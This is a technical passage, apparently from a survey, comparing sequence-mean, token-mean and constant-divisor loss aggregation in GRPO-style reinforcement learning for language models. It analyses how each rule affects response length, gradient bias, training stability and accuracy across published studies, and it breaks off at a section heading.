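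The token mean's divisor also changes from batch to batch. As responses grow from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens during training, the token mean shrinks the update tenfold relative to the constant, and a batch with many long responses counts for less than the batches around it. In Schwab's simulation of an agent, the choice made little difference when the divisor was steady. Dividing by the exact average length of the current policy gave the same initial direction as not dividing, and a final average reward of 0.954 against 0.955. Schwab warns that using the average of a random batch instead would make it a different estimator, which the simulation does not test.

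Under the token mean, the formulas give a token in a long wrong answer the same penalty as a token in a short one. Under the sequence mean, the token in the long answer gets a smaller penalty. Practitioners can easily confuse the two. *What Broke & Why* attributes the thinly spread penalty on long wrong answers to the token mean and recommends the sequence mean as the cure. The guide is right that long responses have more influence under the token mean, but it wrongly treats that influence as an incentive to write longer ones. Switching to the sequence mean to stop responses from growing would add an incentive for long wrong answers.

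### Sign-length coupling

Huang and colleagues object to the token mean for another reason, which they call sign-length coupling. Let $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group be correct. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, each correct response has the advantage $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Multiply the advantage by the number of responses and by their average length to get the total weight on each side:

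$$\text{correct: } \sqrt{k(G-k)}\;L_{\text{correct}} \qquad\quad \text{wrong: } \sqrt{k(G-k)}\;L_{\text{wrong}}$$

The number of responses on each side cancels out, so each side's share of the weight depends only on the average lengths. In the four-response example, the wrong responses average 600 tokens and the correct ones 400, so the wrong responses carry 60 percent of the weight. The split would be the same if one response in sixteen were correct, as long as the averages did not change.

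Wrong responses often are longer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*, found them significantly longer in their own training data and concluded, like Huang and colleagues, that they dominate the gradient under the token mean. (Their method, HAPO, is one of the repairs below.)

As evidence, Huang and colleagues plot the loss during training of a 7-billion-parameter maths model. The loss stays far above zero under the token mean, but close to zero under the sequence mean and their own rule. The plot confirms that wrong responses were longer but shows little else, because longer wrong responses are enough to lift the loss above zero, as in the four-response example.

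### Two meanings of bias

The constant divisor has the same 60–40 split as the token mean, yet it is the rule whose expected update follows the gradient of the success rate. Whether it is biased therefore depends on the definition. Huang and colleagues call an update biased if length shifts the balance between correct and wrong responses. In the Dr. GRPO paper, an update is biased if its average over many samples differs from the gradient that training is supposed to follow.

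The 60–40 split doesn't disturb that average, for a reason that Decugis and colleagues make explicit. Let $\nabla_S$ be the average direction that makes a successful response more likely, and $\nabla_F$ the same for a failed one. Then

$$p\,\nabla_S = -(1-p)\,\nabla_F$$

Making successes more likely and making failures less likely are, on average, the same change, because any probability taken from one goes to the other. Shifting weight between successes and failures therefore changes the size of the average update on a prompt but not its direction. Decugis and colleagues' list of methods includes an extreme case, the classic algorithm REINFORCE without a baseline, which gives wrong responses no weight and still optimizes the plain success rate.

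Decugis and colleagues also class Dr. GRPO as balanced between successes and failures. They differ from Huang and colleagues because the two papers measure balance in different units. Decugis and colleagues use the coefficient on each whole response, and in the example these are +1, +1, −1 and −1, which sum to zero. Huang and colleagues count tokens. The sequence mean is balanced in tokens, but measured by whole responses it puts 64 percent of the weight on the correct ones and 36 percent on the wrong ones. Each rule is therefore unbalanced in the unit where the other is balanced, but this imbalance between correct and wrong responses does not distort the expected direction for a prompt under either rule. The distortion comes from unequal weights among responses with the same reward, which occur under the sequence mean but not under the constant divisor.

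Huang and colleagues' concern still has substance, because training never sees the average. It sees a few samples, and the pushes on correct and wrong responses cancel only imperfectly. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, ask which baseline makes the update least noisy. The general answer is an average of the rewards in which each response counts by the squared size of its gradient. If that grows in proportion to length, the best baseline becomes

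$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i L_i\, r_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

This is the share of tokens that belong to correct responses. In the example it is 800 out of 2,000, or 0.4, while the plain average is 0.5. A correct response then has an advantage of 0.6 and a wrong one −0.4. The two sides are equal again, because 800 tokens times 0.6 and 1,200 tokens times 0.4 both equal 480. The balance that Huang and colleagues want is therefore close to what follows from a theory of noise, without assuming that the unbalanced update pointed in the wrong direction.

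When Hao and colleagues replaced GRPO's advantage with this one and kept the other settings, single-attempt accuracy on three sets of maths problems changed by at most 0.54 points, and it fell on one set. Their comparison also drops the division by the standard deviation, so even that small difference has two possible causes.

Deliberately tilting the weight toward successes or failures has clearer effects. Decugis and colleagues found that extra weight on successes made a model's choice of words less random, while extra weight on failures made it more random. However, they tilted the advantages directly and did not vary response lengths.

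### Four proposed repairs

*Balanced Aggregation* computes a token mean for the correct responses and another for the wrong ones, then weights each by its share of the group:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\sum_t \ell_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of tokens in correct and wrong responses.

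HAPO keeps the token mean and changes the advantage. Every token inherits the reward of its response, and the program subtracts the average over tokens and divides by the standard deviation over tokens:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_{\text{tok}}}{\sigma_{\text{tok}}}$$

HAPO also adjusts the sampling temperature, the clipping and the advantages of individual tokens, which have nothing to do with this repair.

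VL Norm, the proposal of He and colleagues, gives each token in response $i$ a weight that falls with the response's length, and fixes the sum of these weights:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j L_j^{-\alpha}}$$

$M$ is a constant such as the length cap, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. When $\alpha = 0$, the formula reduces to constant normalization.

λ-GRPO lets training choose the weights. It measures how many standard deviations $z_i$ a response's length lies from the group average, then multiplies the response's part of the token mean by

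$$f_i = G\cdot\text{softmax}\big(h_i^{\lambda}\big), \qquad h_i = 1 + \tfrac{1}{9}\,z_i$$

The softmax turns the values into positive shares that add up to one. A positive $\lambda$ gives more weight to long responses, and a negative $\lambda$ gives more weight to short ones. At the starting value of 0, the rule is the plain token mean.

The four-response example separates the two kinds of bias. The middle column shows the share of the update that falls on wrong responses, counted in tokens as Huang and colleagues do. The last column divides the penalty per token for the 800-token wrong response by that for the 400-token one, so a value below 1 means there is an incentive to write longer wrong responses.

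| Rule | Share on wrong responses | Penalty per token, 800 vs 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | 50% | 0.50 |
| Token mean, constant | 60% | 1.00 |
| Balanced Aggregation | 50% | 1.00 |
| HAPO's centring | 50% | 1.00 |
| VL Norm, α = 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| VL Norm, α = 0.75 | 53% | 0.59 |
| λ-GRPO, λ = −1 | 58% | 0.83 |

Balanced Aggregation and HAPO's centring agree in both columns, and the agreement holds for any group with right-or-wrong rewards. Both make the push on each token proportional to $1/N_+$ in correct responses and $1/N_-$ in wrong ones. Hao and colleagues' baseline does the same. Clipping aside, the three methods update the model in the same direction for any one such group and differ only in how much weight they give each group.

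In large groups, this shared rule is also unbiased for each prompt in the strict sense. All correct responses have one weight per token and all wrong ones another, and Schwab shows that such weights preserve the direction of the gradient. A small group, however, may have only one correct response. $N_+$ is then that response's own length, and Balanced Aggregation treats it as the sequence mean does, so padding it to twice the length halves its reward per token. Padding a lone wrong response to twice its length likewise halves its penalty per token. Such groups are common for very hard and very easy problems.

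λ-GRPO raises a different question, which is what $\lambda$ learns. Wang and colleagues train it by gradient descent on the same loss as the model, and they expect it to find how much each response should contribute given how length relates to reward. But the loss also falls whenever weight moves from wrong responses to correct ones, whether or not the model improves. In the four-response example, the first step would make $\lambda$ negative, simply because the longest response is wrong. Once $\lambda$ differs from 0, responses with the same reward have different weights, and the update is no longer unbiased. The range of the weights limits the damage. Even at $\lambda = -1$ they run only from 0.86 for the longest response to 1.17 for the shortest.

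### Is VL Norm unbiased?

He et al. claim that VL Norm is unbiased for every value of $\alpha$. In their proof, they treat the gradient from each response as an independent measurement of the true gradient, with more noise in longer responses. Any weighted average of these measurements has the right expected value as long as the weights have a fixed sum. By a standard result in statistics, the average is least noisy when each measurement's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, which leads to $\alpha = 1$.

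The result applies only if the weights are independent of what they multiply. Here they are not, because the model produces the length along with the text. The same problem undermined He and colleagues' account of bias in the other rules. In the earlier example with three kinds of response, every 800-token response was wrong, so their gradients only make that kind of response less likely. They do not measure the same quantity as the gradients from the 400-token responses, some of which were correct.

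Schwab gives the exact expected update for a prompt when the weight $w$ depends on the response:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(R-b)\,\nabla\log P\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[wR] - b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[w]$$

If $w$ is constant, the last term vanishes, leaving the gradient of the success rate. With $w = 1/L$, the first term raises the average of $R/L$, which favours short correct responses. The second lowers the average of $1/L$, which favours long responses whether or not they are correct. In large groups, VL Norm with $\alpha = 1$ divides this update by the average of $1/L$, which changes its size but not its direction.

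Within any one group, VL Norm with $\alpha = 1$ is exactly the sequence mean multiplied by the harmonic mean of the group's response lengths divided by $M$. For the four responses, this factor is $384/M$. VL Norm stops the steps from shrinking as responses grow, but it keeps the incentive to lengthen wrong responses. The $\alpha = 0.75$ that He and colleagues use for maths weakens that incentive somewhat, and only $\alpha = 0$ removes it. The method may still train better models than its rivals, but an unbiased gradient would not be the reason.

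### Is equal influence worth wanting?

No weighting by length alone can meet all the goals of these papers. Ding, Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in July 2026, in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. The conflict arises when two wrong responses differ in length. An update that follows the gradient of the success rate must give their tokens the same weight, but giving the two responses equal influence, counted in tokens, requires less weight on each token of the longer one.

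Ding and colleagues represent the choice as a family of per-token weights, $L^{\alpha-1}$, where $L$ is the response length. At $\alpha = 1$ the weight is constant and the update is unbiased, at $\alpha = 0$ every response has the same total weight, and values in between trade one property for the other. (VL Norm's exponent runs the opposite way, so its 1 corresponds to $\alpha = 0$ here.) The theorem depends on which policies a model can represent, and it has exceptions. For example, if all correct responses to a prompt have one length and all wrong ones another, the sequence mean satisfies both requirements.

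There are reasons to doubt that equal influence is valuable in itself, which makes the theorem less troubling. If influence means how far a response moves the model, giving responses equal weight doesn't give them equal influence. Before any division by length, that distance grows with the square root of length. The sequence mean divides by the full length, so a 200-token response moves the model twice as far as an 800-token one. Equal distances would require dividing by the square root of length ($\alpha = 1/2$), halfway between the sequence mean and the constant.

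Long responses shouldn't always get less weight per token, either. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list every object in crowded images. A good response that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may have a tenth as many. The sequence mean would then give each token in the good response a tenth of the weight of a token in the short one. *Falcon Perception-HD* argues that this would teach the model to list fewer objects, and uses a constant divisor instead. The difference in weight doesn't establish that by itself, because the sequence mean also penalizes each token of the short response ten times as heavily when that response scores below average. The argument also depends on the paper's observation that, early in training, shorter responses are more likely to score above average.

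The better argument for equal influence is that it reduces noise, but a program can also do that without creating an incentive about length, by sampling more responses, choosing a better baseline or training a critic, the second network that PPO uses. All of these take extra computation, and the amount rises with length. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which compares PPO and GRPO, finds that spreading one reward over more actions makes the gradient noisier, and that GRPO needs larger batches to match PPO as tasks get longer. Sampling more responses to short maths problems takes little computation, so it can replace dividing by length. It may take too much for an agent that needs dozens of turns and tens of thousands of tokens to earn one reward, which makes a biased but less noisy update easier to defend.

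## What happened to length and accuracy when the rules were compared?

The published comparisons agree most about the length of wrong responses. Both studies that separated wrong from correct responses found that wrong ones were longer under the sequence mean than under another rule, either in absolute terms or relative to correct ones. Accuracy differed less, by about a point on most maths tests, and which rule scored higher depended on the model. Each comparison appears to rest on a single training run per rule, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

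### Do wrong responses get longer?

Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a *base model* (one that has only learned to continue text). They trained it on competition problems from the MATH dataset, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five maths benchmarks, the two trained models had similar accuracy, but the Dr. GRPO model's wrong responses were substantially shorter. The paper plots the lengths without giving numbers and specifies the length cap only in its published code. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also showed less growth under Dr. GRPO.

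Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very hard prompts. If long reasoning earns more reward on those prompts, removing that division could by itself slow the growth of responses. The March 2025 paper includes no run that removes only one of the two divisions.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, come closer to isolating the length term by comparing the sequence mean with the token mean while keeping the standard deviation in both. During training, they tracked the length gap as a share of the average response length. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training with the sequence mean was unstable, and wrong responses were much longer than correct ones. The same happened with DRPO, which also averages within each response. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B,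 which had already learned to write long reasoning traces from a larger model, training was stable with both the sequence mean and DRPO.

Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much responses to the same prompt vary in length. In the first ten steps, the standard deviation of these lengths was 1.10 times their mean for the base model and 0.45 times for the distilled one. They argue that dividing by such different lengths makes the updates erratic.

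The replicator equation suggests a further reason. Under the sequence mean, wrong responses can only get longer if their lengths vary, because training lengthens them by selecting the longer ones. If those lengths follow a log-normal distribution, the pressure to lengthen grows with the square of the ratio that Nohara and colleagues measured. It would then be about six times as strong on the base model, assuming that wrong responses vary in length as much as responses in general.

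This evidence is limited, partly because the two models differ in more than the spread of their response lengths. The group's preliminary runs on the base model used a cap of about 8,000 tokens and a coarser number format, whereas the distilled model had a cap of about 16,000. The length gap between incorrect and correct responses would also widen if correct responses became shorter, and the paper does not report the two lengths separately.

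The same group also tried to reproduce another method, GFPO, and the result indirectly supports the padding argument. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained only on the 8 shortest, so the longest wrong responses were not penalized. In both models, responses ended up longer than under the plain token mean. Nohara and colleagues suspect that the model must train on long wrong responses to learn to avoid them. However, GFPO's developers had reported shorter responses, and the filter also withholds reward from long correct responses, so it pushes length both up and down.

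In the earlier measurement from *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GRPO lengthened wrong answers by 5 percent, from an average of 281 tokens to 295. The measurement covers 100 problems and a model that solved 76 percent of the full test set before training. If the model answered each problem once, the starting average rests on only about 24 wrong answers, and the 14-token increase could easily be noise. The paper presents its own method as a cure for a "length explosion" late in GRPO training, but this measurement comes after only 100 steps, while another comparison in the paper uses step 2,500. The paper doesn't test a second aggregation rule.

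Much larger changes in length have occurred in both correct and wrong responses. Liu and colleagues compared the lengths, in characters, of responses to 500 MATH problems from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO, and from its base model.

| Responses | Before training | After training | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

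Wrong responses were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones before and after training. If dividing by length had mainly stretched wrong responses, this ratio should have risen. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the averages leave out responses that hit the length limit and the mix of problems behind each average changed as the model improved. The sequence mean could still have contributed to the growth even though correct and wrong responses grew by the same proportion, because a habit that training favours in wrong responses may spread to correct ones. Responses may also have grown because longer reasoning earned more reward.

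### How much does accuracy change?

*DAPO* reports that the token mean raised the AIME 2024 score, averaged over 32 attempts, by one point. The experiment started from plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and added one technique at a time, with about 17,000 maths problems and a cap of 20,480 tokens.

| Technique added | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| Ignoring responses that hit the cap | 36 | 6 |
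| Looser upper limit in clipping | 38 | 2 |
| Gradual penalty near the cap | 41 | 3 |
| Token mean | 42 | 1 |
| Replacing prompts that the model always or never solves | 50 | 8 |

A gain of one point is about the size of the noise in such a test. Repeated AIME evaluations by Mu and colleagues differed by up to 0.78 points, even with 64 attempts each. With half as many attempts, the noise would be about 1.4 times as large, and a second training run would add more. The order of the steps may also matter, because the program already penalised responses near the cap when the token mean was added, so the token mean may have had less to correct. *DAPO* reports that the token mean adds little accuracy and recommends it for stability and what it calls healthier growth in length.

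The Dr. GRPO paper's best-known score is 43.3 percent on AIME 2024, by a model with 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained that model only with Dr. GRPO, so the score is not evidence about the rule.

He et al. ran the comparison that the Dr. GRPO paper lacks, but they report accuracy, not the length of wrong responses. They compared the sequence mean, the token mean and the constant using the same advantage, still divided by the standard deviation, and ran the original Dr. GRPO separately. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems and on Countdown. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best version saved during training, averaged over eight attempts per problem. The maths figure is a weighted average over four benchmarks.

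| Task, model size, length cap | Sequence mean | Token mean | Constant | Original Dr. GRPO | VL Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B, 3,072 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 75.5 | 84.7 |
| Countdown, 3B, 8,192 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 89.8 |
| Countdown, 7B, 3,072 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| Maths, 3B, 3,072 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Maths, 3B, 8,192 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
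| Maths, 7B, 3,072 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |

On maths, the sequence mean, the token mean and the constant reach accuracies within a point of each other. On Countdown, the sequence mean beats the constant by 3.0 to 5.5 points. Dividing by the standard deviation has no consistent effect. Removing it from the constant rule lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in one Countdown setting and raised it by 1.9 in another, so comparing GRPO with the full Dr. GRPO, which changes both, can overstate or understate the effect of the aggregation rule.

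He and colleagues attribute the Countdown results to noise. Models often ran past the length cap on this task, and these very long responses dominated the gradient unless the aggregation rule reduced their weight. This explanation seems plausible.

The Countdown scores don't show that the sequence mean's length incentives are useful, because rules with the same incentives have scores that differ just as much. Within any one group, the token mean and the constant push the model in the same direction, but their scores differ by 1.4 to 2.2 points. The sequence mean and VL Norm, at the setting used for Countdown, also push it in the same direction within a group, but their scores differ by up to 3.6 points. The sequence mean and the token mean, which have different incentives, differ by 1.1 to 3.3 points. Step size, the relative weight of different prompts and luck could therefore explain gaps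 of this size.

The scoring method adds to the uncertainty because He and colleagues tested each model every 50 steps and reported the best result, which favours a rule whose accuracy fluctuates. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, the 3-billion-parameter model with the shorter cap scored 12.1 percent under the constant, 8.8 under the sequence mean and 5.8 under the token mean. The constant's lead is the opposite of what the Countdown results would suggest. AIME has only 30 problems, so these differences are also unreliable.

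### Does the best rule depend on the model?

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the token mean worked better on a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, while the sequence mean worked better in most settings on Qwen3-8B, an *aligned* model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions and reason. The base model learned faster with the token mean and reached higher accuracy, especially on hard problems. The training sets held 5,000 maths problems each, at different levels of difficulty, and the length cap was 8,192 tokens.

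*Tricks or Traps?* explains this by saying that aligned models already reason in a stable way, so giving every token equal weight is unnecessary or even harmful, but it doesn't test that explanation. The comparison shows only smoothed accuracy curves, not response lengths. The aligned models also improved by only about 2 percent during training, which leaves little room for one rule to beat another.

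Huang and colleagues report a similar reversal. They trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and an aligned one, Qwen3-1.7B, for 500 steps on each of two sets of maths problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. They capped responses at 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five maths benchmarks and one coding benchmark, first at its peak and then at the last step.

| Model and data | Sequence mean | Token mean | Balanced Aggregation |
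|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.78 → 34.46 | 35.95 → 33.64 | 36.34 → 34.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.05 → 31.72 | 35.39 → 32.92 | 34.23 → 33.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.47 → 44.81 | 48.76 → 43.60 | 49.28 → 46.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.12 → 46.14 | 48.42 → 43.49 | 48.79 → 46.40 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the token mean suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the sequence mean suits Qwen3-1.7B, but two of the eight comparisons between these rules had the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished 0.82 points higher with the sequence mean on DAPO-17k, and Qwen3-1.7B peaked 0.30 points higher with the token mean on Polaris.

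The pattern is weaker still in the other measure, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in eight attempts. By that measure, Qwen3-1.7B did better with the token mean in three of four comparisons, and four of the eight comparisons overall contradict the conclusion. The reversal in average accuracy may be real, but repeating each run once could change it.

The proposed explanation is based on response length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses vary more in length, which should hurt the sequence mean because that rule gives each token in a long response little weight. Qwen3-1.7B has a larger length gap between correct and wrong responses, which should hurt the token mean because that rule shifts weight towards wrong responses. But the models also differ in size, prior training and length cap, and with only two models, any of these differences would fit the results equally well.

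The paper's loss plot, described earlier, fits poorly with this account. Huang and colleagues treat it as evidence that the token mean causes a harmful imbalance, but the plot is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model on which they say the token mean works better. Either the imbalance does little harm on that model, or something else outweighs the harm.

Nohara and colleagues' results add some support for the idea that length variation matters, since the sequence mean was unstable on their base model, where lengths varied a lot, and stable on the distilled one. He and colleagues' results don't fit a simple division between base and aligned models. They used only base models, yet the sequence mean beat the token mean in every Countdown setting and in two of three maths settings. *Tricks or Traps?* recommends the token mean for base models and the sequence mean for aligned ones, which is a reasonable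 starting point for Qwen3 on maths problems but not a general rule.

### Which rule trains more stably?

The studies also reach different conclusions about stability, partly because they measure it differently. One common measure is *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. A sudden rise often means the text is becoming random.

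*DAPO* found that entropy and response length rose excessively under the sequence mean, and attributes this to the rule penalizing long, low-quality responses too weakly. On Countdown, He and colleagues saw sudden spikes in entropy under the token mean and the constant, often with drops in accuracy. In their maths runs, entropy didn't differ noticeably between the rules.

Both observations could be correct. Under the sequence mean, long bad responses can accumulate over many updates, while under the other two rules a few of them can disrupt the model in a single update. Which problem is worse would depend on how often responses are extremely long and how many other responses in the batch dilute them. Neither study tests this, and their models, tasks and caps are too different for a direct comparison.

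In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, accuracy fell from its peak to its final value by an average of 3.7 points with the token mean, 2.6 with the sequence mean and 2.0 with Balanced Aggregation. The token mean had the largest drop in all four settings, though on Polaris with Qwen2.5-Math-7B its drop was only 0.14 points larger than the sequence mean's. Balanced Aggregation's smaller average drop is better evidence for it than its peak accuracy, which was the highest of the three in only two of the four settings.

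He et al. calculate the correlation between accuracy and the number of training steps, where 1 means a steady rise. Averaged over their six settings, it is 0.98 for VL Norm, 0.85 for the token mean, 0.78 for the sequence mean and 0.72 for the constant. One Countdown run that scored 0.13 pulls down the constant's average. The measure also doesn't separate instability from fast learning, since a model that improves quickly and then levels off scores lower than one that improves slowly throughout. On Countdown, the sequence mean learned quickly for about 300 steps and made less progress afterwards, which may partly explain its low score.

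A training run can fail by chance. When Nohara and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty, one run broke down after the probabilities computed by the text-generating program and the training program drifted apart. They restarted it with identical settings, and it finished normally. Researchers who ran each rule only once could have attributed either outcome to the rule.

### Does a change in length improve accuracy?

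In their main experiments, Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three models, mostly by varying the strength of explicit penalties on length, and compared average response length with accuracy. In many cases, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. This suggests that a rule's effect on length is not enough to determine its effect on accuracy.

The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version trained with a length penalty solved 24.7 percent of problems with responses of about 6,600 tokens. The version trained with the token mean and no penalty solved 19.5 percent with responses of more than 12,000 tokens. On the harder AIME 2025, the same model's accuracy kept rising with response length, from 13.3 percent to 21.5 percent at the longest responses in the experiment.

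When Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem, the most common answer was correct more often as responses grew longer. But individual responses also disagreed with that answer more often, so the accuracy of a single attempt could fall. The decline remained when they raised the token limit in testing from 32,000 to 64,000, so truncated responses are an unlikely cause.

Dr. GRPO could therefore plausibly shorten wrong responses without lowering accuracy, as Liu and colleagues report. A model whose responses are longer than is useful can write less without becoming less accurate, but the same change may reduce accuracy on problems that need more reasoning. Most of the length differences in this experiment, however, came from penalties in the reward. These penalties apply to responses that the checker has marked correct, and sometimes to wrong ones too, so they may affect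 accuracy differently from an aggregation rule that produces the same average length.

### Does the sequence mean favour brevity or rambling?

Summaries of this research contradict each other. *Tricks or Traps?* warns that the sequence mean may bias training towards brevity. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, warn that GRPO artificially lengthens responses. In the guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) blames the token mean for rambling and recommends the sequence mean instead.

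Splitting responses by correctness reconciles the first two accounts. The sequence mean favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones, so "brevity" and "rambling" each describe half of the effect. *Tricks or Traps?* mentions both halves in one sentence, which warns about brevity and adds that long wrong responses receive too little penalty. The effect on overall average length depends on the lengths the model already produces and on how many of its responses are correct.

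The experiments give more support to the claim that the sequence mean lengthens wrong responses than to the claim that it shortens correct ones. The evidence for longer wrong responses comes from the curves of Liu and colleagues and the length gap in Nohara and colleagues, with weak support from the 14 extra tokens in *R²PO*. No study in this group reports that the sequence mean made correct responses shorter. Correct responses stayed the same length in *R²PO*, grew eightfold in R1-Zero, and grew slightly in the experiment by Samineni and colleagues described earlier.

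These results don't rule out a pull towards brevity, because something else may also have lengthened the responses. If longer reasoning earned more reward, correct responses could grow under every rule and still grow less under the sequence mean. Testing this requires comparing the length of correct responses under two rules with everything else held fixed, preferably on the same problems, because a change in which problems the model solves could also change the length.

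Verma confuses influence with incentive, as explained earlier, and treating correct and incorrect responses separately doesn't fix that error. Verma's chapter opens with two runs that differ only in aggregation. One drifts towards concise answers and the other learns to ramble, but Verma gives no measured lengths for either. The chapter also presents Dr. GRPO as a cure for the token mean's bias, although Dr. GRPO removed the division by each response's own length, which the chapter recommends adding.

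Verma advises switching to the sequence mean when responses grow and accuracy stays flat. But Liu and colleagues observed a similar pattern under GRPO, which already used the sequence mean. Before switching, it helps to plot the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately, ideally for a fixed set of problems. If only the wrong responses are growing and the program uses the sequence mean, its weak penalty on long responses is a likely cause. If both are growing, the reward itself may favour longer reasoning, and changing the aggregation rule may do little.

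### Results by rule

The table combines findings from different models and tasks, so its rows do not form a ranking.

| Rule | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | Unchanged after 100 steps in *R²PO*; not compared with another rule | Longer than with Dr. GRPO; much longer than correct ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Unstable on that model; smaller late losses than the token mean in Huang and colleagues | Best of the three main rules on Countdown; often ahead on aligned models |
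| Token mean | Not reported separately | Not reported separately; no large length gap noted on Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Steadier in *DAPO*; entropy spikes on Countdown; largest late losses in Huang and colleagues | One point higher in *DAPO*; ahead on Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Constant, standard deviation kept | Not reported | Not reported | Entropy spikes on Countdown | Lowest of the three main rules on Countdown; within a point of the others on maths |
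| Dr. GRPO (constant, no standard deviation) | No figures given | Substantially shorter than with GRPO | Entropy spikes on Countdown | Similar to GRPO on maths; lower on Countdown |
| Balanced Aggregation | Not reported | Not reported | Smallest average loss after the peak | Highest final score in three of four settings |
| VL Norm | Not reported | Not reported | Steadiest rise in accuracy on average | Highest in five of six settings |

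## Which other training settings strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect?

The length cap, the clipping, the scaling of the advantages and how the program splits a batch all change how much a token in a long response counts. Some of these settings can bias a neutral rule toward length, and a common coding shortcut can turn the token mean into the sequence mean without any change to the configuration file.

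### Responses that hit the cap

A response that reaches the length cap usually stops before it gives an answer, so the checker marks it wrong. Suppose that seven of eight responses are 2,000 tokens long and the eighth is cut off at 20,000. Under the sequence mean, each token in the cut-off response has a tenth of the weight of a token in the others, and the response has an eighth of the total weight. Under the token mean, the cut-off response has 59 percent of the total.

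It isn't obvious which is better, because a cut-off response may be rambling or may be good reasoning that needed another thousand tokens. NVIDIA's guide to its NeMo RL training library, *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, gives the second possibility as the reason for *overlong filtering*, an option that leaves cut-off responses out of the loss. A similar filter accounted for six of the points DAPO gained on AIME 2024. Filtering has a larger effect under the token mean, where it removes 59 percent of the weight in this example, compared with 12.5 percent under the sequence mean.

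NVIDIA's filter keeps cut-off responses in the group's average reward, which creates an incentive to run past the length cap rather than finish with a wrong answer. If the group's success rate is $b$, a correct response has an advantage of $1-b$ and a finished wrong one has $-b$, but a cut-off response has an effective advantage of 0.

Suppose a response is close to the cap and would be right with probability $g$ if the model stopped and guessed. Guessing has an expected advantage of $g - b$. Without the filter, a cut-off response gets $-b$, so guessing is better whenever $g > 0$. With the filter, a cut-off response gets zero, so guessing is better only if $g > b$. The filter therefore removes the incentive to stop early with a poor guess, but it also removes the penalty for never finishing.

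Cut-off responses still become rarer under the filter, but slowly. With a constant divisor, and if training could adjust each response's probability separately, cut-off responses that make up 10 percent of the total would decline at a tenth of the speed they would without the filter. If the average reward also excluded them, their share would not change at all. This fits the GFPO experiment of Nohara and colleagues, where responses ended up longer when training ignored the longest ones in each group.

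A tight cap can also remove the signal altogether. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, call this reward starvation: if the cap cuts off every response in a group before the answer, all rewards are zero and so are all advantages. For a problem that the model solves within the cap with probability $p$, a group of $S$ independent responses contains both right and wrong ones with probability

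$$1 - p^S - (1-p)^S$$

With eight responses, that is 99 percent at $p = 0.5$ but only 15 percent at $p = 0.02$.

Their remedy is to put three problems into one prompt, with a shared cap of 8,000 tokens and credit for every correct answer completed before the cap. Extra reasoning on one problem then lowers the reward only if it leaves too few tokens for another correct answer. In a training run of an 8-billion-parameter model, the average length of these joint responses fell from 6,867 tokens over the first 50 steps to 5,034 over the last 50 of 1,000, while the accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509. The reward contained no length penalty, so a cap can shorten reasoning without one. Overlong filtering would defeat this method by discarding credit for the finished answers along with the unfinished one.

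### Penalties that start before the cap

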